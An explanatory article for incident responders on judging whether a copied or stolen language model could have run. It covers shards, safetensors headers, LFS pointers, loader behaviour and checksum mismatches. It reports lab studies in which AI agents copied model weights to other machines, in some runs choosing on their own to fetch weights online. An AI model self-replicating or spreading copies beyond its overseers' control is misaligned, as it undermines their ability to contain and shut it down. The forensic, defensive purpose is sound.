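# Signs that a copied AI model could not have run

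## What a copied model needs in order to run

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a set of files. An employee can leak these files, or an intruder can steal them. An AI agent, which is a model that can issue commands on a computer through a surrounding program, can also copy them to another machine, and several agents have done so in laboratory tests. Investigators who find a copy want to know whether it could have worked. Often there is an obvious problem. For example, half the files may be missing, or the destination machine (the computer where the copy was found or to which it was sent) may have only a small fraction of the memory the model needs. How much such a problem proves depends on what a model needs in order to run and on what "could not run" means.

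Whether a copied model can run changes what incident responders have to do. Engineers have so far contained stray agents by switching the models off, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian news report that relays TechCrunch, but security experts warn in it that control gets harder if copies keep working on other devices. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) from the research group Palisade Research, says that responders must disable every copy of an agent that spreads by itself. Responders who find a working copy therefore have to isolate that machine and then search for the next. A copy is inert if it could not produce output in the state and place in which investigators found it. An inert copy is less urgent, and people will judge the incident less serious,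 but it is still a leak if somebody could finish or repair the copy later.

### The parts of a runnable copy

Most of any copy consists of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and there are usually billions of them. As vamshinr points out in the blog post *The gap nobody talks about*, a downloaded model contains no executable program. The post lists the contents of the folder for Meta's Llama-3-8B as a configuration file, some tokenizer files and the weights. Generating text requires a separate program, the inference engine, which loads the weights and computes the model's output.

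The configuration file lists the model's architecture settings, such as its number of layers. The tokenizer is the table and rules that convert between text and the numbers a model uses. A saved set of weights, called a checkpoint, usually includes these small files because the weights are hard to load without them.

A checkpoint stores its weights in named blocks called tensors, each typically one matrix in one layer. Large checkpoints are split into several files, called shards, with an index file that lists which shard holds each tensor. *Loading models*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs a large public hub for AI models, shows the index of a model of about 29 GB split into six shards. The table for the model's input is in shard 1, along with parts of the first layer, and the matrix that produces its output is in shard 6. Each shard also has its own list of tensors. In safetensors,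 a common format for weights that Hugging Face documents, this list is a header at the start of the file that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. An investigator with both lists can often work out exactly which tensors a damaged copy lacks.

### How an inference engine starts a model

vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, begins with one of the smallest files. As vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* explains, the engine decides whether a model exists at all by looking for the configuration file. A folder with every weight in place and no configuration file therefore counts as no model. If the file is there, vLLM takes the name of the architecture from it and looks that name up in its own registry. A name that is not in the registry means an unsupported model, and the start ends there. Hugging Face's own software library has a way round this for unusual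 architectures, because it can import model code that comes with the checkpoint, provided the operator has switched on a setting that permits it. An absent configuration file would stop the process at this stage, and so would absent model code.

Before the vLLM engine loads any weights, it checks whether the graphics chip (GPU) supports the model's number type and whether enough of the chip's memory is free, according to Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, which describes the code as of August 2025. An ordinary start stops here if too little memory is free.

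A model that needs more memory than a machine has may still run, because an operator can reduce how much it needs. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The largest model that copied its own weights in the Palisade tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion weights and took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight. At two bytes each, a common size without quantization, it would have needed about 244 GB, and the two chips that Air and colleagues gave it had only 80 GB each. An operator can also use offloading, which keeps part of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and fetches them when needed. Hugging Face provides a setting that offloads an entire model to disk, though this makes the model slower.

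Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its weight blocks, called experts, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves a good deal of computation but doesn't reduce storage, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be available.

After the checks, the engine builds the architecture and reads the tensors into it. Hugging Face's guide explains that between these two steps, the full architecture can exist with random numbers in place of the trained weights. In that state the model can compute, but its output is meaningless. vLLM has a setting that skips the real weights altogether, and a loader that tolerates missing weights can leave random numbers in some blocks and continue. The fact that a model "started" therefore does not establish that it was usable.

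Several signs that a copied model could not have run appear at the loading stage. With most loaders, a model normally won't start if a shard is missing, a file is incomplete, the engine can't read the format, or the files are encrypted and the machine has no key. vLLM looks for safetensors files first, then falls back on an older format from PyTorch, the software library underneath many models.

A copied file may load without an error even if its checksum doesn't match the original's. A checksum is a short value that a program computes from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. Investigators can compare the two checksums to see whether the files differ, but vLLM's account of its start-up includes no such comparison.

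After loading the weights into memory, the engine runs a trial computation and measures how much memory is left for its cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. A model whose weights barely fit can fail at this point because too little memory is left.

When the engine receives a prompt, the tokenizer turns the text into numbers, the model computes a score for each possible next token, the engine picks one, and the tokenizer turns it back into text. The engine repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. Without a tokenizer, the model can't take in text or produce readable output, but the tokenizer is one of the easier parts to replace. vLLM has an option to use another model's tokenizer, which helps if the two models share the same token table. Otherwise, the output is nonsense.

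### A running model and a replica of an agent

A copied model that meets the requirements described so far can answer prompts, but a copied agent needs more than that.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether agents could copy themselves to a second machine. They counted a replica only if it was a separate, running copy that had the same functionality as the original and would survive if the original stopped. Copying and pasting the files was not enough. The folder that the agents had to copy held the weights, the scripts that start the model server, the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives), the tools through which the model issues commands, a module that keeps the conversation history, and the main program that connects these parts. There was also a list of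 required software packages, but Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary ones off it, so even a perfect copy of the folder would not start until the agent noticed and filled the gap.

They counted a trial as a success if both the model server and the agent program ran on the destination machine and responded, which a tester checked by sending the agent a greeting. This shows that the parts are connected, but little about whether the copy works as well as the original. Air and colleagues also treat the weights, the prompts and the surrounding program (the "harness") as the three things to copy. For their main results, they require even less, only that the copied model answers requests. They separately evaluate whether the copy can break into another machine and set up a further copy there, which is much better evidence that the whole agent was copied intact.

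The model that does the copying can be different from the model that gets copied. Claude and GPT models took part in the Palisade tests, but outsiders can use those models only through their makers' servers, and an agent built on one has no access to its own weights. Air and colleagues had them copy Qwen's weights instead. A successful run left a working Qwen model on the destination machine but made no copy of Claude or GPT.

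The opposite case, an agent program without weights, is easier to miss. The program can still act by sending its prompts to a model on someone else's server. Pan and colleagues mostly avoided such systems because the copy would depend on a server that nobody had copied, and would stop when the provider shut that server down. An investigator should look for a connection to a remote model before calling a folder without weights inert.

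### Four claims about a copy that did not work

Somebody who writes that a copied model "could not run" may mean any of these:

1. The copy did not run.
2. It could not run as found.
3. It could not have run on that machine by any means available there.
4. It could never have run anywhere.

Each goes further than the one above it and needs its own kind of evidence. For example, investigators might find five of the 29 GB model's six shards on a rented server.

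Showing that the copy did not run requires the machine's history. Air and colleagues list some of the traces that a self-copying agent leaves, including new vLLM processes and unusual GPU activity. A trustworthy record without any such trace is decent evidence that the copy did not run. The missing shard doesn't help much, because the copy may have run before somebody deleted that file. The ordering of the four claims therefore holds only for a copy whose state has stayed the same.

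It is much easier to establish that the copy could not run as found. Investigators can duplicate the disk, use the same engine and settings on equivalent hardware, run the start command and watch it fail. If the error lists tensors that the index file assigns to the sixth shard, that confirms the copy could not run as found. A single sign usually supports only this claim. Even then, investigators have to confirm that the sign prevents the model from starting, since a checksum mismatch, for example, may not.

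Claiming that a copied model could not have run by any means available on that machine requires an inventory of those means. The inventory covers whether the disk holds another copy of the shard, whether there is a second engine or spare ordinary memory for offloading, and whether the server had an internet connection and a person or agent able to use it. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent decided, without any suggestion from the researchers, to download the weights from Hugging Face rather than copy them from the first machine. A missing shard may therefore cause only a short delay if the model is public and the server is connected. It matters far more if the model is secret, because there is no public source for the shard.

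Unfamiliar hardware is weaker evidence than it seems that a copied model could not have run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with only 9 billion weights got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tested it on.

To show that a copy could never have run anywhere, investigators would have to rule out bigger machines, other software and every outside source for the missing parts. A shortage of memory on one computer is not enough proof, because files can move and several small machines can sometimes do the work of a large one. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic researchers ran a model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. It also reports their caveat that they do not yet have a full "rogue replicator",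 so the experiment shows that pooled hardware can run a model but leaves open whether a stray copy could organise such a pool for itself. The strongest evidence that a copy could never have run would be a loss of information that nobody could restore, and checking for that means looking well beyond the destination machine. In the case of the five shards, the sixth presumably still exists wherever the original does.

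## Missing, empty and cut-off weight files

A directory listing will usually show whether a shard is missing, because shard file names usually include the total number of shards, as in `model-00006-of-00006.safetensors`. Checking whether each shard is complete takes a little more work. For safetensors files, an examiner can do this without loading the model, often by reading only the start of each file.

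### The layout of a safetensors file

The format's official description, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into a length, a header and the data. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, the length of the header in bytes. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The header gives each tensor's name, number type and shape, and two offsets that mark where its data begins and ends in the rest of the file.

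The offsets count from the start of the data, so the first tensor begins at 0. The second offset points one byte past the tensor's end, which means that the difference between the two offsets is the tensor's size. The format allows no gaps. Each tensor has to begin where the one before it ended, and the last has to end exactly where the file ends. An examiner can therefore compute the correct length of any shard from its header:

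length of the file = 8 + N + the largest end offset

Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, the part of the library's source code that reads these files, contains an example small enough to check by hand. Its one tensor, "test", is a two-by-two grid of 32-bit integers. Four numbers at four bytes each take 16 bytes, so the offsets are 0 and 16. The header is 60 characters long, so N is 60, and the whole file should be 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes.

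Suppose a transfer broke off and left only the first part of this file. If five bytes arrived, the library can't read N and returns the error HeaderTooSmall. If 40 arrived, it can read N but the header is incomplete, so it returns InvalidHeaderLength. If 75 arrived, the header is complete but the data is nine bytes short, so it returns MetadataIncompleteBuffer. An examiner can tell from the error roughly where the file ends. A real shard is several gigabytes and its header is a tiny fraction of that, so a transfer that breaks off at a random point will almost always cause MetadataIncompleteBuffer. Surplus bytes at the end of a file cause the same error.

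The library used to be less strict. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the library by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists as its first finding that the code did not compare the tensors' offsets with the total size of the data. The current code makes this check, so an examiner who wants to know what would have happened on a particular machine should test with the version of the library on that machine.

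These tests check only lengths and positions. As Hugging Face notes, the library doesn't check the tensors' values, so a file of the right length passes even if its numbers are wrong.

### Listing the tensors that a copy lacks

The headers cover only the shards that are present, so an examiner needs the index file to find out what the missing ones held. The index lists which shard holds each tensor and gives the total size of the model, as the guide from Hugging Face shows. For the 29 GB model with six shards, the total is 28,966,928,384 bytes. If the sixth shard is missing, the copy lacks every tensor that the index assigns to it. The index doesn't give the size of each shard, but the examiner can work out the size of the missing shard's data by subtracting the data in the other five from the total. If two shards are missing, this gives only their combined size.

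Sometimes the index file is missing too. Tensor names usually contain the layer number, and the configuration file gives the number of layers, so an examiner can still spot a gap in the numbering. A lone weight file without an index isn't suspicious in itself, because Hugging Face's library now splits a checkpoint automatically only if it is larger than 50 GB.

If a shard is cut off, its header is enough to work out which tensors survive. For example, if a shard should have 5 GB of data after its header but only the first 3 GB are there, every tensor with an end offset of up to 3 GB is intact. One tensor is probably cut off at that point, and all later ones are missing. The library rejects the whole file with a MetadataIncompleteBuffer error, but a short script can still read the intact tensors and save them to a new file with a correct header. The error is therefore good evidence that the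 copy could not run as found, but poor evidence that the shard was useless. Whether a model still works without the lost tensors depends on which ones they are, and researchers have tested this.

### A 16-byte shard that was complete

In 2026 a user downloaded a version of GLM-5.2, a large language model with public weights, that had been converted for an inference engine called Colibri. The download was between 370 and 400 GB, but one of its shards was only 16 bytes long. The user expected about 2.68 GB and asked about the shard on Hugging Face's forum, in a thread called *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*. The main reply thoroughly examines the shard, and most of its steps would also work on a leaked copy.

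The respondent first ruled out a failed download. Two public repositories offered the converted model, and both had a 16-byte file in this position with the same checksum. The record of the original upload also listed that size and checksum. In hexadecimal, the file is one `08` byte, seven `00` bytes, `7b`, `7d`, and six `20` bytes.

The first eight bytes store the header's length, which is 8, with the least significant byte first. The codes `7b` and `7d` are opening and closing curly brackets, which make an empty JSON object, and each `20` is a space. Hugging Face's code adds spaces to pad every header to a multiple of eight bytes. The file has no tensors and therefore no data, so its correct length is 8 + 8 + 0 = 16 bytes. It is a valid and complete safetensors file with nothing in it. The respondent opened it with the safetensors library, which gave no error and returned an empty list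 of tensors.

To find out why the converter would write such a file, the respondent traced it back to its source. The original checkpoint has 141 shards, and the converter goes through them in order, writing one output file for each. The output numbers start at 0, so output 136 comes from shard 137. The respondent read that shard's header over the internet, without downloading the roughly 5.36 GB of data, and compared it with the original's index file. Both had the same 852 entries, all belonging to layer 78.

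GLM-5.2 has 78 ordinary layers, numbered 0 to 77 in the checkpoint. Layer 78 is an extra component for predicting tokens, and the converter handles it in a separate pass, which writes files whose names begin with `out-mtp`. In the normal pass, the converter skips the layer's 426 weight tensors. The other 426 entries are scale factors for those weights, which the converter doesn't keep as separate tensors in any layer. This left nothing to save, but the converter wrote a file anyway because that part of the program doesn't check whether the result is empty. When the respondent used the safetensors library to save an empty set of tensors, the file had the same size and checksum as the published one.

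The neighbouring files fit this explanation:

| Output file | Tensors that the normal pass keeps | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| 134 | 426 | about 2.69 GB |
| 135 | 137 | about 0.89 GB |
| 136 | 0 | 16 bytes |
| 137 | 342 | about 2.15 GB |
| 138 | 426 | about 2.69 GB |

Shard 137 was the only one of the 141 source shards from which the normal pass would keep nothing. If the converter had treated layer 78 like the others, its 426 weight tensors would presumably have taken up about 2.69 GB, close to the size the user expected.

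The respondent acknowledges that the analysis shows only that the current converter would produce this file, not that it did. The uploader converted the model before the date of the converter code that the respondent read, and the model's description doesn't give the version used. The respondent also acknowledges that the analysis doesn't establish whether the converter's author wanted an empty placeholder there, or whether every version of Colibri ignores one. The respondent advises the user to try starting the model but doesn't report having done so.

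The weights of layer 78 should be in the `out-mtp` files, and the respondent suggests looking there if Colibri reports a missing tensor. If those files are absent or incomplete, the copy does lack part of the model, although the 16-byte file is still exactly as the converter made it.

The respondent could trace the empty shard because the original checkpoint is public. If the model were secret, an outside investigator could still tell that a 16-byte shard is valid and empty, but would need the developer's index file to learn which tensors the original shard contained.

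### Pointers and links

Other small files contain no weights because the weights are stored elsewhere. Many people copy models from public repositories with Git, a version-control program that handles large files badly. An extension called Git LFS keeps large files on a separate server and puts a short text file, called a pointer, in the repository in place of each one. The Git LFS specification requires a pointer to be smaller than 1,024 bytes and to include the real file's size and SHA-256 checksum. Hugging Face's *git-large / model.safetensors* is a typical example, with a 135-byte pointer for a 1.58 GB weight file. Anyone who copies such a repository without working LFS software gets only the pointers.

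A loader that reads a pointer as weights usually fails with the error HeaderTooLarge. The pointer begins with "version" and a space. If the library reads those eight characters as the header length N, it gets about 2.3 quintillion bytes, far above its limit of 100 million. In *safetensors_rust.SafetensorError*, a 2024 GitHub discussion, one participant tells others with this error that LFS had not worked and the weights had never been there. In *HeaderTooLarge Error*, caiofelix cloned a repository four times and got the same error each time. Downloading the weight files manually solved the problem.

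HeaderTooLarge doesn't prove that a file is a pointer, because nearly any text in place of the weights gives an impossibly large N. For example, a download program may have saved a server's error message under the name of the file it requested. An examiner has to open the file to see what it contains.

If every weight file in a folder is a pointer, that is very strong evidence that the copy in that folder could not run as found. Investigators still need to search the rest of the disk. Git LFS stores the files it downloads in a hidden folder, `.git/lfs/objects`, under names based on their checksums, so a search for files ending in `.safetensors` would miss them. Pointers can also be a deliberate first step in downloading a model. In the forum thread *Error*, a user clones a repository with the download of large files switched off, then fetches them with a second command. Anyone with access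 to the server can do the same. Each pointer also identifies the missing file exactly, which helps investigators establish what somebody meant to copy.

Symbolic links, which are tiny files that contain only the location of another file, cause similar trouble. IBM's *SafetensorError* (2024) describes a user who had to transfer a 70-billion-weight version of Llama to a computing cluster without internet access. The transferred weight files were links to the real ones, and the model did not start, even though the cluster had eight GPUs and 600 GB of memory for it.

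The error in IBM's case was MetadataIncompleteBuffer, which is a little odd because a link without its target should produce a "file not found" error. The library returns MetadataIncompleteBuffer only after it has read a complete header, so at least the beginning of one real weight file must have reached the cluster. Investigators who find broken links can read the locations in them to learn where the weights were on the machine the copy came from.

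### Shards of zero bytes

Even an empty file can be correct. NVIDIA's *Lyra 2.0* (2026) describes a model, released in April 2026, that generates a 3D scene from a single image. One folder of the model's checkpoint has 64 shards. A user trying to set up the model reported in the thread *Shards __32_0 through __63_0 (half of model/model/) are 0 bytes* that the first 32 were about 2.1 GB each and the other 32 were empty. Hugging Face's server also listed those 32 files as zero bytes, so the user's network was not at fault. The user concluded that half of the upload had failed. A reply, apparently from the Lyra team, said that the checkpoint was correct and that the empty files were normal, "due to DCP allocation".

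Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) is PyTorch's system for saving a model from many processes at once. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) explains that DCP produces at least one file for each process. The unbroken run of empty files from 32 to 63 could mean that 64 processes took part and only 32 had anything to save. An upload that stopped halfway would explain the empty files equally well.

The user also found an LFS pointer for one of the empty shards, with a SHA-256 checksum that begins `3769d293`. Under the Git LFS specification, an empty file is its own pointer, so it has no text pointer, and the SHA-256 checksum of empty data begins `e3b0c442`. The pointer seems to refer to a file that isn't empty, and the reply doesn't mention this. NVIDIA presumably knows what is in its own checkpoint, so the reply is probably right, but nobody in the thread showed that it is.

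An examiner could check whether the empty shards are harmless by reading the checkpoint's `.metadata` file, which records where each tensor is stored. If it places no tensor in shards 32 to 63, those shards can be empty without harm. A missing `.metadata` file also matters, even when all the shards are full. *Cosmos-H2R*, rooty2020's description of another checkpoint in this format, marks the file as required for loading.

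Processes sometimes fail to save their part of a checkpoint. In the thread *Torch.distributed.dcp.save does not save on all ranks*, a user training a model on eight GPUs reports that some processes did not write their shards, although occasionally all of them did. A gap in the files of such a checkpoint could mean that data was really lost, but the loss would have happened before anyone copied the files, so the original would have the same gap.

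### Unfinished downloads and reserved space

An unfinished download can cut off the end of a genuine weight file. In the forum thread *Model download freezing at exact percentage*, a user describes a 15.9 GB weight file whose download stopped at about 2 GB on three machines. The download program hung there without reporting an error. Another participant reproduced the problem and got past 2.5 GB after switching off Xet, Hugging Face's newer transfer system. A newer test version of the Xet software also failed, but it stopped with an explicit error.

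The user later reported that the whole file had arrived. An investigator who examined the disk during the stall would have found about an eighth of it. An incomplete file is therefore weak evidence about what happened after the examination, unless the investigator also cut the machine's connection or stopped the download.

*Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes* lists the usual traces of an interrupted download. The local file's size or checksum differs from the published one, the logs may show timeouts, and the download folder may contain a file ending in `.incomplete`. These traces help distinguish an interrupted download from a complete copy that somebody later damaged or partly deleted, and that may have run before then.

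A weight file can have the right size and still be incomplete, because the length that a file system reports can be larger than the amount of data on the disk. Some programs reserve the full length at the start and fill it in as the data arrives. If such a program stops early, the unfilled parts read as zeros. If the header arrived, the file still passes the safetensors library's tests, which don't cover values. The model may then start without an error, with zeros in place of some of its weights.

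Examiners can often detect a weight file with missing data by comparing its reported length with the disk space it takes up. The comparison fails if the copying program reserved actual disk space for the whole file, because the two figures then agree. It can also raise a false alarm on a disk that compresses its files. A safer check is to read the data and look for long stretches of zeros, or to compare the file's checksum with the original's if that is available.

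### What loaders do when tensors are missing

If the index file assigns tensors to a shard that isn't on the disk, a loader that follows the index stops when it can't open the shard. The result is harder to predict when every file opens but the files together don't contain the whole model. This can happen by accident, when a program saves an incomplete checkpoint, or deliberately, when someone deletes a missing shard's entries from the index file so that the loader doesn't try to open it.

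Transformers is Hugging Face's main library for running models. If a tensor is missing from the checkpoint, the library's current source code (Hugging Face, 2025) fills its place with new starting values, usually random numbers, logs a warning labelled MISSING, and continues. If a tensor has the wrong shape, the library stops with an error unless the operator has set it to ignore such mismatches. It also stops if it can't convert a tensor to the form the model needs. If the checkpoint contains tensors the model doesn't use, the library only gives a warning.

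Although a tensor of the wrong shape stops the load, a missing one does not, because people often load a model to train it for a new task. An answer in the thread *Model weights warning while loading any model from HuggingFace models* gives the standard example, in which a user loads BERT, an older language model, as a text classifier. The checkpoint has no weights for the classifying part, so the library fills that part with random numbers and shows a routine warning that advises the user to train it.

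The same kind of warning can also appear when the lost weights are essential. In *"Some weights were not used" message with AutoModel*, a user gets the warning when loading a Llama model they had trained on several GPUs. It covers the table for the model's input, the matrix that produces its output, and the final normalization weights. With random numbers in the input table and output matrix, the model's output would be meaningless. An examiner who finds a log entry showing that a copied model started should therefore check the surrounding lines for such a warning.

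Other loading functions are stricter. Lightrun's *wrong layernorm weight names in bert base uncased checkpoint*, a copy of a GitHub issue, describes loading the same BERT checkpoint with two of them. Transformers loaded it with a warning about a single tensor. PyTorch's own function stopped with an error and listed missing tensors, including normalization weights that Transformers had not warned about. As the title suggests, the file contained those weights under different names. Transformers evidently accepted the old names, but PyTorch's function did not.

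So a loader can report a tensor as missing when nothing is missing from the checkpoint. In *Missing lm_head.weight*, HERRYDEMO describes getting such a report for a model's output matrix with Transformers 5.5.4. The model's makers replied that a training program had overwritten the configuration file and that the model did not yet support version 5 of the library. They recommended an older version and supplied no new weights. Some models use the same matrix for input and output and store it only once, and a wrong setting in the configuration file can make the output matrix appear to be missing.

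To find out which of these situations applies, an examiner can load the model in Transformers with `output_loading_info=True`, which a reply in *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning* points out, and get a full list of missing and unexpected tensors. The examiner can then look for each missing name in the shard headers. If a tensor of the right shape is there under a similar name, it is probably the one the loader failed to find, and renaming it or changing the library version may be enough to fix the copy.

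## Checksum mismatches

A copied shard can have the right length and contain every tensor under the right name, yet still differ from the original. Investigators usually discover this by comparing checksums. A mismatch alone does not support the conclusion that the copy was corrupted or that it could not have run.

### What a checksum establishes

The usual checksum for model files is SHA-256, a 256-bit number computed from the whole file and written as 64 hexadecimal digits. There are more possible files than 256-bit numbers, so some different files must share a checksum, but nobody has published such a pair. If two files have the same checksum, an examiner can treat them as identical.

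A mismatch shows only that at least one byte differs. Changing a single bit alters about half the bits of the checksum, and so does replacing the entire file, so the examiner can't tell from the two checksums how much has changed, where, or whether the change matters. For example, if a weight is 0.5 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number type, flipping its lowest bit gives 0.50390625, which would hardly matter, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could well ruin the output.

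### Why the checksums may differ

Damage to the copy can cause a checksum mismatch. An interrupted transfer, a failed disk, or a program that doesn't finish writing a file can leave missing or wrong bytes. The damage may also have happened after the copy was last used, for example if the system overwrote part of a deleted shard.

Repackaging a model changes its files but not its weights. Because the 29 GB model with six shards is below the 50 GB limit for automatic splitting, anyone who loads it with Hugging Face's library and saves it again gets one large file. Its checksum matches none of the six originals, even if every weight is the same. A similar problem occurs with GGUF, a format many people use to run models on their own computers. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, allows one file to hold the weights, the architecture settings and the tokenizer, so a small correction to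 the settings changes the checksum of the file that contains the weights.

People also change weights deliberately, by quantization or by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The changed copy will not match the original, but it normally works. The mismatch may even be a hint that the copy ran, because fine-tuning involves running the model, and people often quantize a model to fit it on a smaller machine.

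Someone can also hide data in a weight file. Trail of Bits warned that, before the safetensors library checked for surplus bytes, an attacker could append data to make a file valid in two formats at once, so that two programs would read it differently. The extra data changed the checksum but not the tensors.

Finally, an intact copy may fail to match because the reference checksum is the wrong one. Publishers replace files, so a copy from an earlier revision may not match the current checksum. A publisher's page can also show more than one checksum for the same file. The page for a 988 MB weight file from Zaynes, *testing_lf / model.safetensors*, gives a SHA-256 checksum that begins `8872d66d` and a "Xet hash" that begins `d005f513`. The Xet hash belongs to Hugging Face's Xet storage system, which splits files into chunks. Both have 64 digits, so an examiner could easily compare the SHA-256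 checksum of a perfect copy with the Xet hash and find a mismatch.

### One added header entry

The 84-byte safetensors file with one tensor, "test", is small enough to show how repackaging works. Its header is:

`{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

As Hugging Face explains, the format also allows a header entry called `__metadata__`, which holds free-form text. Suppose a program adds one to record that the file is for PyTorch:

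`{"__metadata__":{"format":"pt"},"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

The new entry and its comma take up 31 characters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Header length, N | 60 bytes | 91 bytes |
| Position of the first data byte in the file | 68 | 99 |
| Offsets of the tensor "test" | 0 and 16 | 0 and 16 |
| Tensor data | 16 bytes | the same 16 bytes |
| Length of the file | 84 bytes | 115 bytes |

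The tensor's offsets stay the same because they count from the start of the data. The SHA-256 checksum of the whole file changes because the first eight bytes and the header are different, but a checksum of the 16 data bytes alone stays the same. A program that loads either file gets the same four numbers.

Comparing the two files byte by byte would not help much either. All the data has moved 31 places, so in a real shard most bytes would differ from those at the same positions in the original, and the whole file would look damaged.

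### Comparing tensors instead of files

A better test is to compute a checksum of each tensor's data and compare it with that of the tensor of the same name in the original. For safetensors files, a short script can read both headers, check that the names, number types and shapes agree, and compute a checksum of the bytes between each tensor's two offsets. If the shard boundaries differ, the script has to collect the tensors from all the shards first. The examiner needs either the original files or a list of tensor checksums made from them.

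The inference engine llama.cpp includes a tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, for checking the weights in GGUF files. According to its documentation, ordinary checksum programs cover the entire file, so they are a poor way to check the weights if somebody has updated the other contents. The tool computes a checksum for each tensor and one for all the tensor data together. In the documentation's example, a test file with ten tensors produces eleven SHA-256 checksums, which the user saves in a text file called a manifest. When the user later checks the file against the manifest, the tool prints "Ok" beside each line that still matches, so the user can see which tensors have changed.

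The tool's default checksum is xxh64, which is fast and meant mainly for developers' automated tests. It is adequate for detecting accidental damage, but an investigator should use SHA-256, because xxh64 isn't designed to prevent someone from deliberately making a different file with the same checksum. The tool is still distributed, and Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026) is its manual page.

Another program, `gguf-checksum`, ignores the order of the tensors and other fields. Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* warns that its overall checksum will not match one from an ordinary SHA-256 program, so confusing the two is another way to get a wrong reference checksum.

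The pattern of differences often points to the cause:

| Result | Likely cause | Can the weights still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Every tensor matches | Repackaging or an edited header | Yes |
| A few tensors differ, in one continuous stretch of data | Damage | It depends on the tensors and the size of the errors |
| Most tensors differ, but their types and shapes match | Fine-tuning or another revision | Normally yes |
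| Many tensors have a shorter number type | Quantization | Normally yes, if the engine supports the type |

The second and third rows can be hard to tell apart, because some kinds of fine-tuning change only a few tensors. In that case the examiner should look at the numbers in the changed tensors. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes throughout a tensor, whereas damage tends to leave a run of zeros or values of an implausible size.

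Comparing tensors can also give a false alarm if somebody has converted the model to another format. According to ggml, the data in a GGUF file may differ from the original because of quantization, and a converter may rearrange tensors to make the model run faster. The specification includes code that reorders the rows of certain matrices in Llama models. GGUF also has its own standard tensor names. A working GGUF copy may therefore match few or none of the tensors in a safetensors original. An examiner can avoid this problem by converting the original with the same program and settings, then comparing the two GGUF files. If nobody knows which version of the converter made the copy, the examiner can undo the rearrangement and check whether the remaining differences are small enough to be rounding errors.

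### How damaged weights can load without an error

Neither safetensors nor GGUF includes a checksum of its own data. A publisher could put one in the `__metadata__` entry of a safetensors header, but Hugging Face's description of the format doesn't require programs to check it. The safetensors library even accepts infinity and "not a number", a code for an invalid result, as weights.

A GGUF file starts with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. The metadata comes next, then each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position. The specification has no field for a checksum, so a program would need a reference from outside the file to verify the weights.

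vLLM, for example, apparently does not compare a model's weights with a reference checksum at start-up, so it can load wrong values without reporting an error. Researchers have altered weights on purpose to study how much wrong values harm the output.

Download software doesn't necessarily catch the damage either. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older release of its download library, shows that an ordinary download stops with the error "Consistency check failed" if the file's size differs from the expected size. The library doesn't compute a checksum at this point.

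The size check catches a file that has been cut off. In *OSError*, superbigtree describes getting this error while downloading Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. Only 1.30 GB of a 4.78 GB shard had reached the disk because the disk was full. The size check would miss a file of the right length with wrong bytes. Wrong bytes are more likely to come from a faulty disk or memory than from the network, since an encrypted connection detects changes made in transit.

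One user uploaded a 12.2 GB model to Hugging Face in PyTorch's older format, and the checksum on the website matched the one on the user's computer. When the user downloaded the file again, it was 11.7 GB, had a different checksum and would not open. The same thing happened with a direct download and with two installations of a program for running models. Units alone don't explain the difference in size, because a computer that counts in powers of two would show 12.2 billion bytes as about 11.4 GB.

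The checksum matched after the upload, so the data was probably lost during the download, though nobody established the cause. Files in this format are usually ZIP archives, which have their table of contents at the end, so losing the end would explain why the file didn't open. The checksum mismatch added little, since the missing half gigabyte was already good evidence of damage. The user still had the complete original, so the damaged download didn't prove that the model was lost.

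### Verification tools

The most convenient tool for checking a copy of a model on Hugging Face is the command `hf cache verify`. According to the proposal that introduced it (Hugging Face, 2025), the command gets the list of files in the online repository, matches them with the local files, notes any that are missing on either side, and then computes and compares the checksums of the rest. It also works on an ordinary folder, so it can check a copy that somebody has moved out of the download program's own storage.

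According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the command checks against the main revision unless the user names another. An intact copy of an earlier revision can therefore fail the check. Missing files produce only a warning unless the user adds an option to turn it into an error, so a script that looks only for errors could pass a copy that lacks a shard.

An examiner who has only the disk and no connection to Hugging Face may still find the expected checksums in the file names, if the download program's storage folder is intact. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the program names each stored file after an identifier from the server. For large files in Git LFS, this identifier is the SHA-256 checksum, so the examiner can compute the file's checksum and compare it with the name. This also avoids the problem of revisions, because the name dates from the download.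 Smaller files have names based on SHA-1, an older checksum. Git adds a short prefix to a file's contents before computing it, so an ordinary SHA-1 program gives a different result even if the file is intact.

Other tools use a list of expected checksums that comes with the model. The *verify download* command in Llama Stack, a toolkit for Meta's Llama models, reads this list from `checklist.chk` in the model's folder. This works offline, but someone who changes the weights can also change the list.

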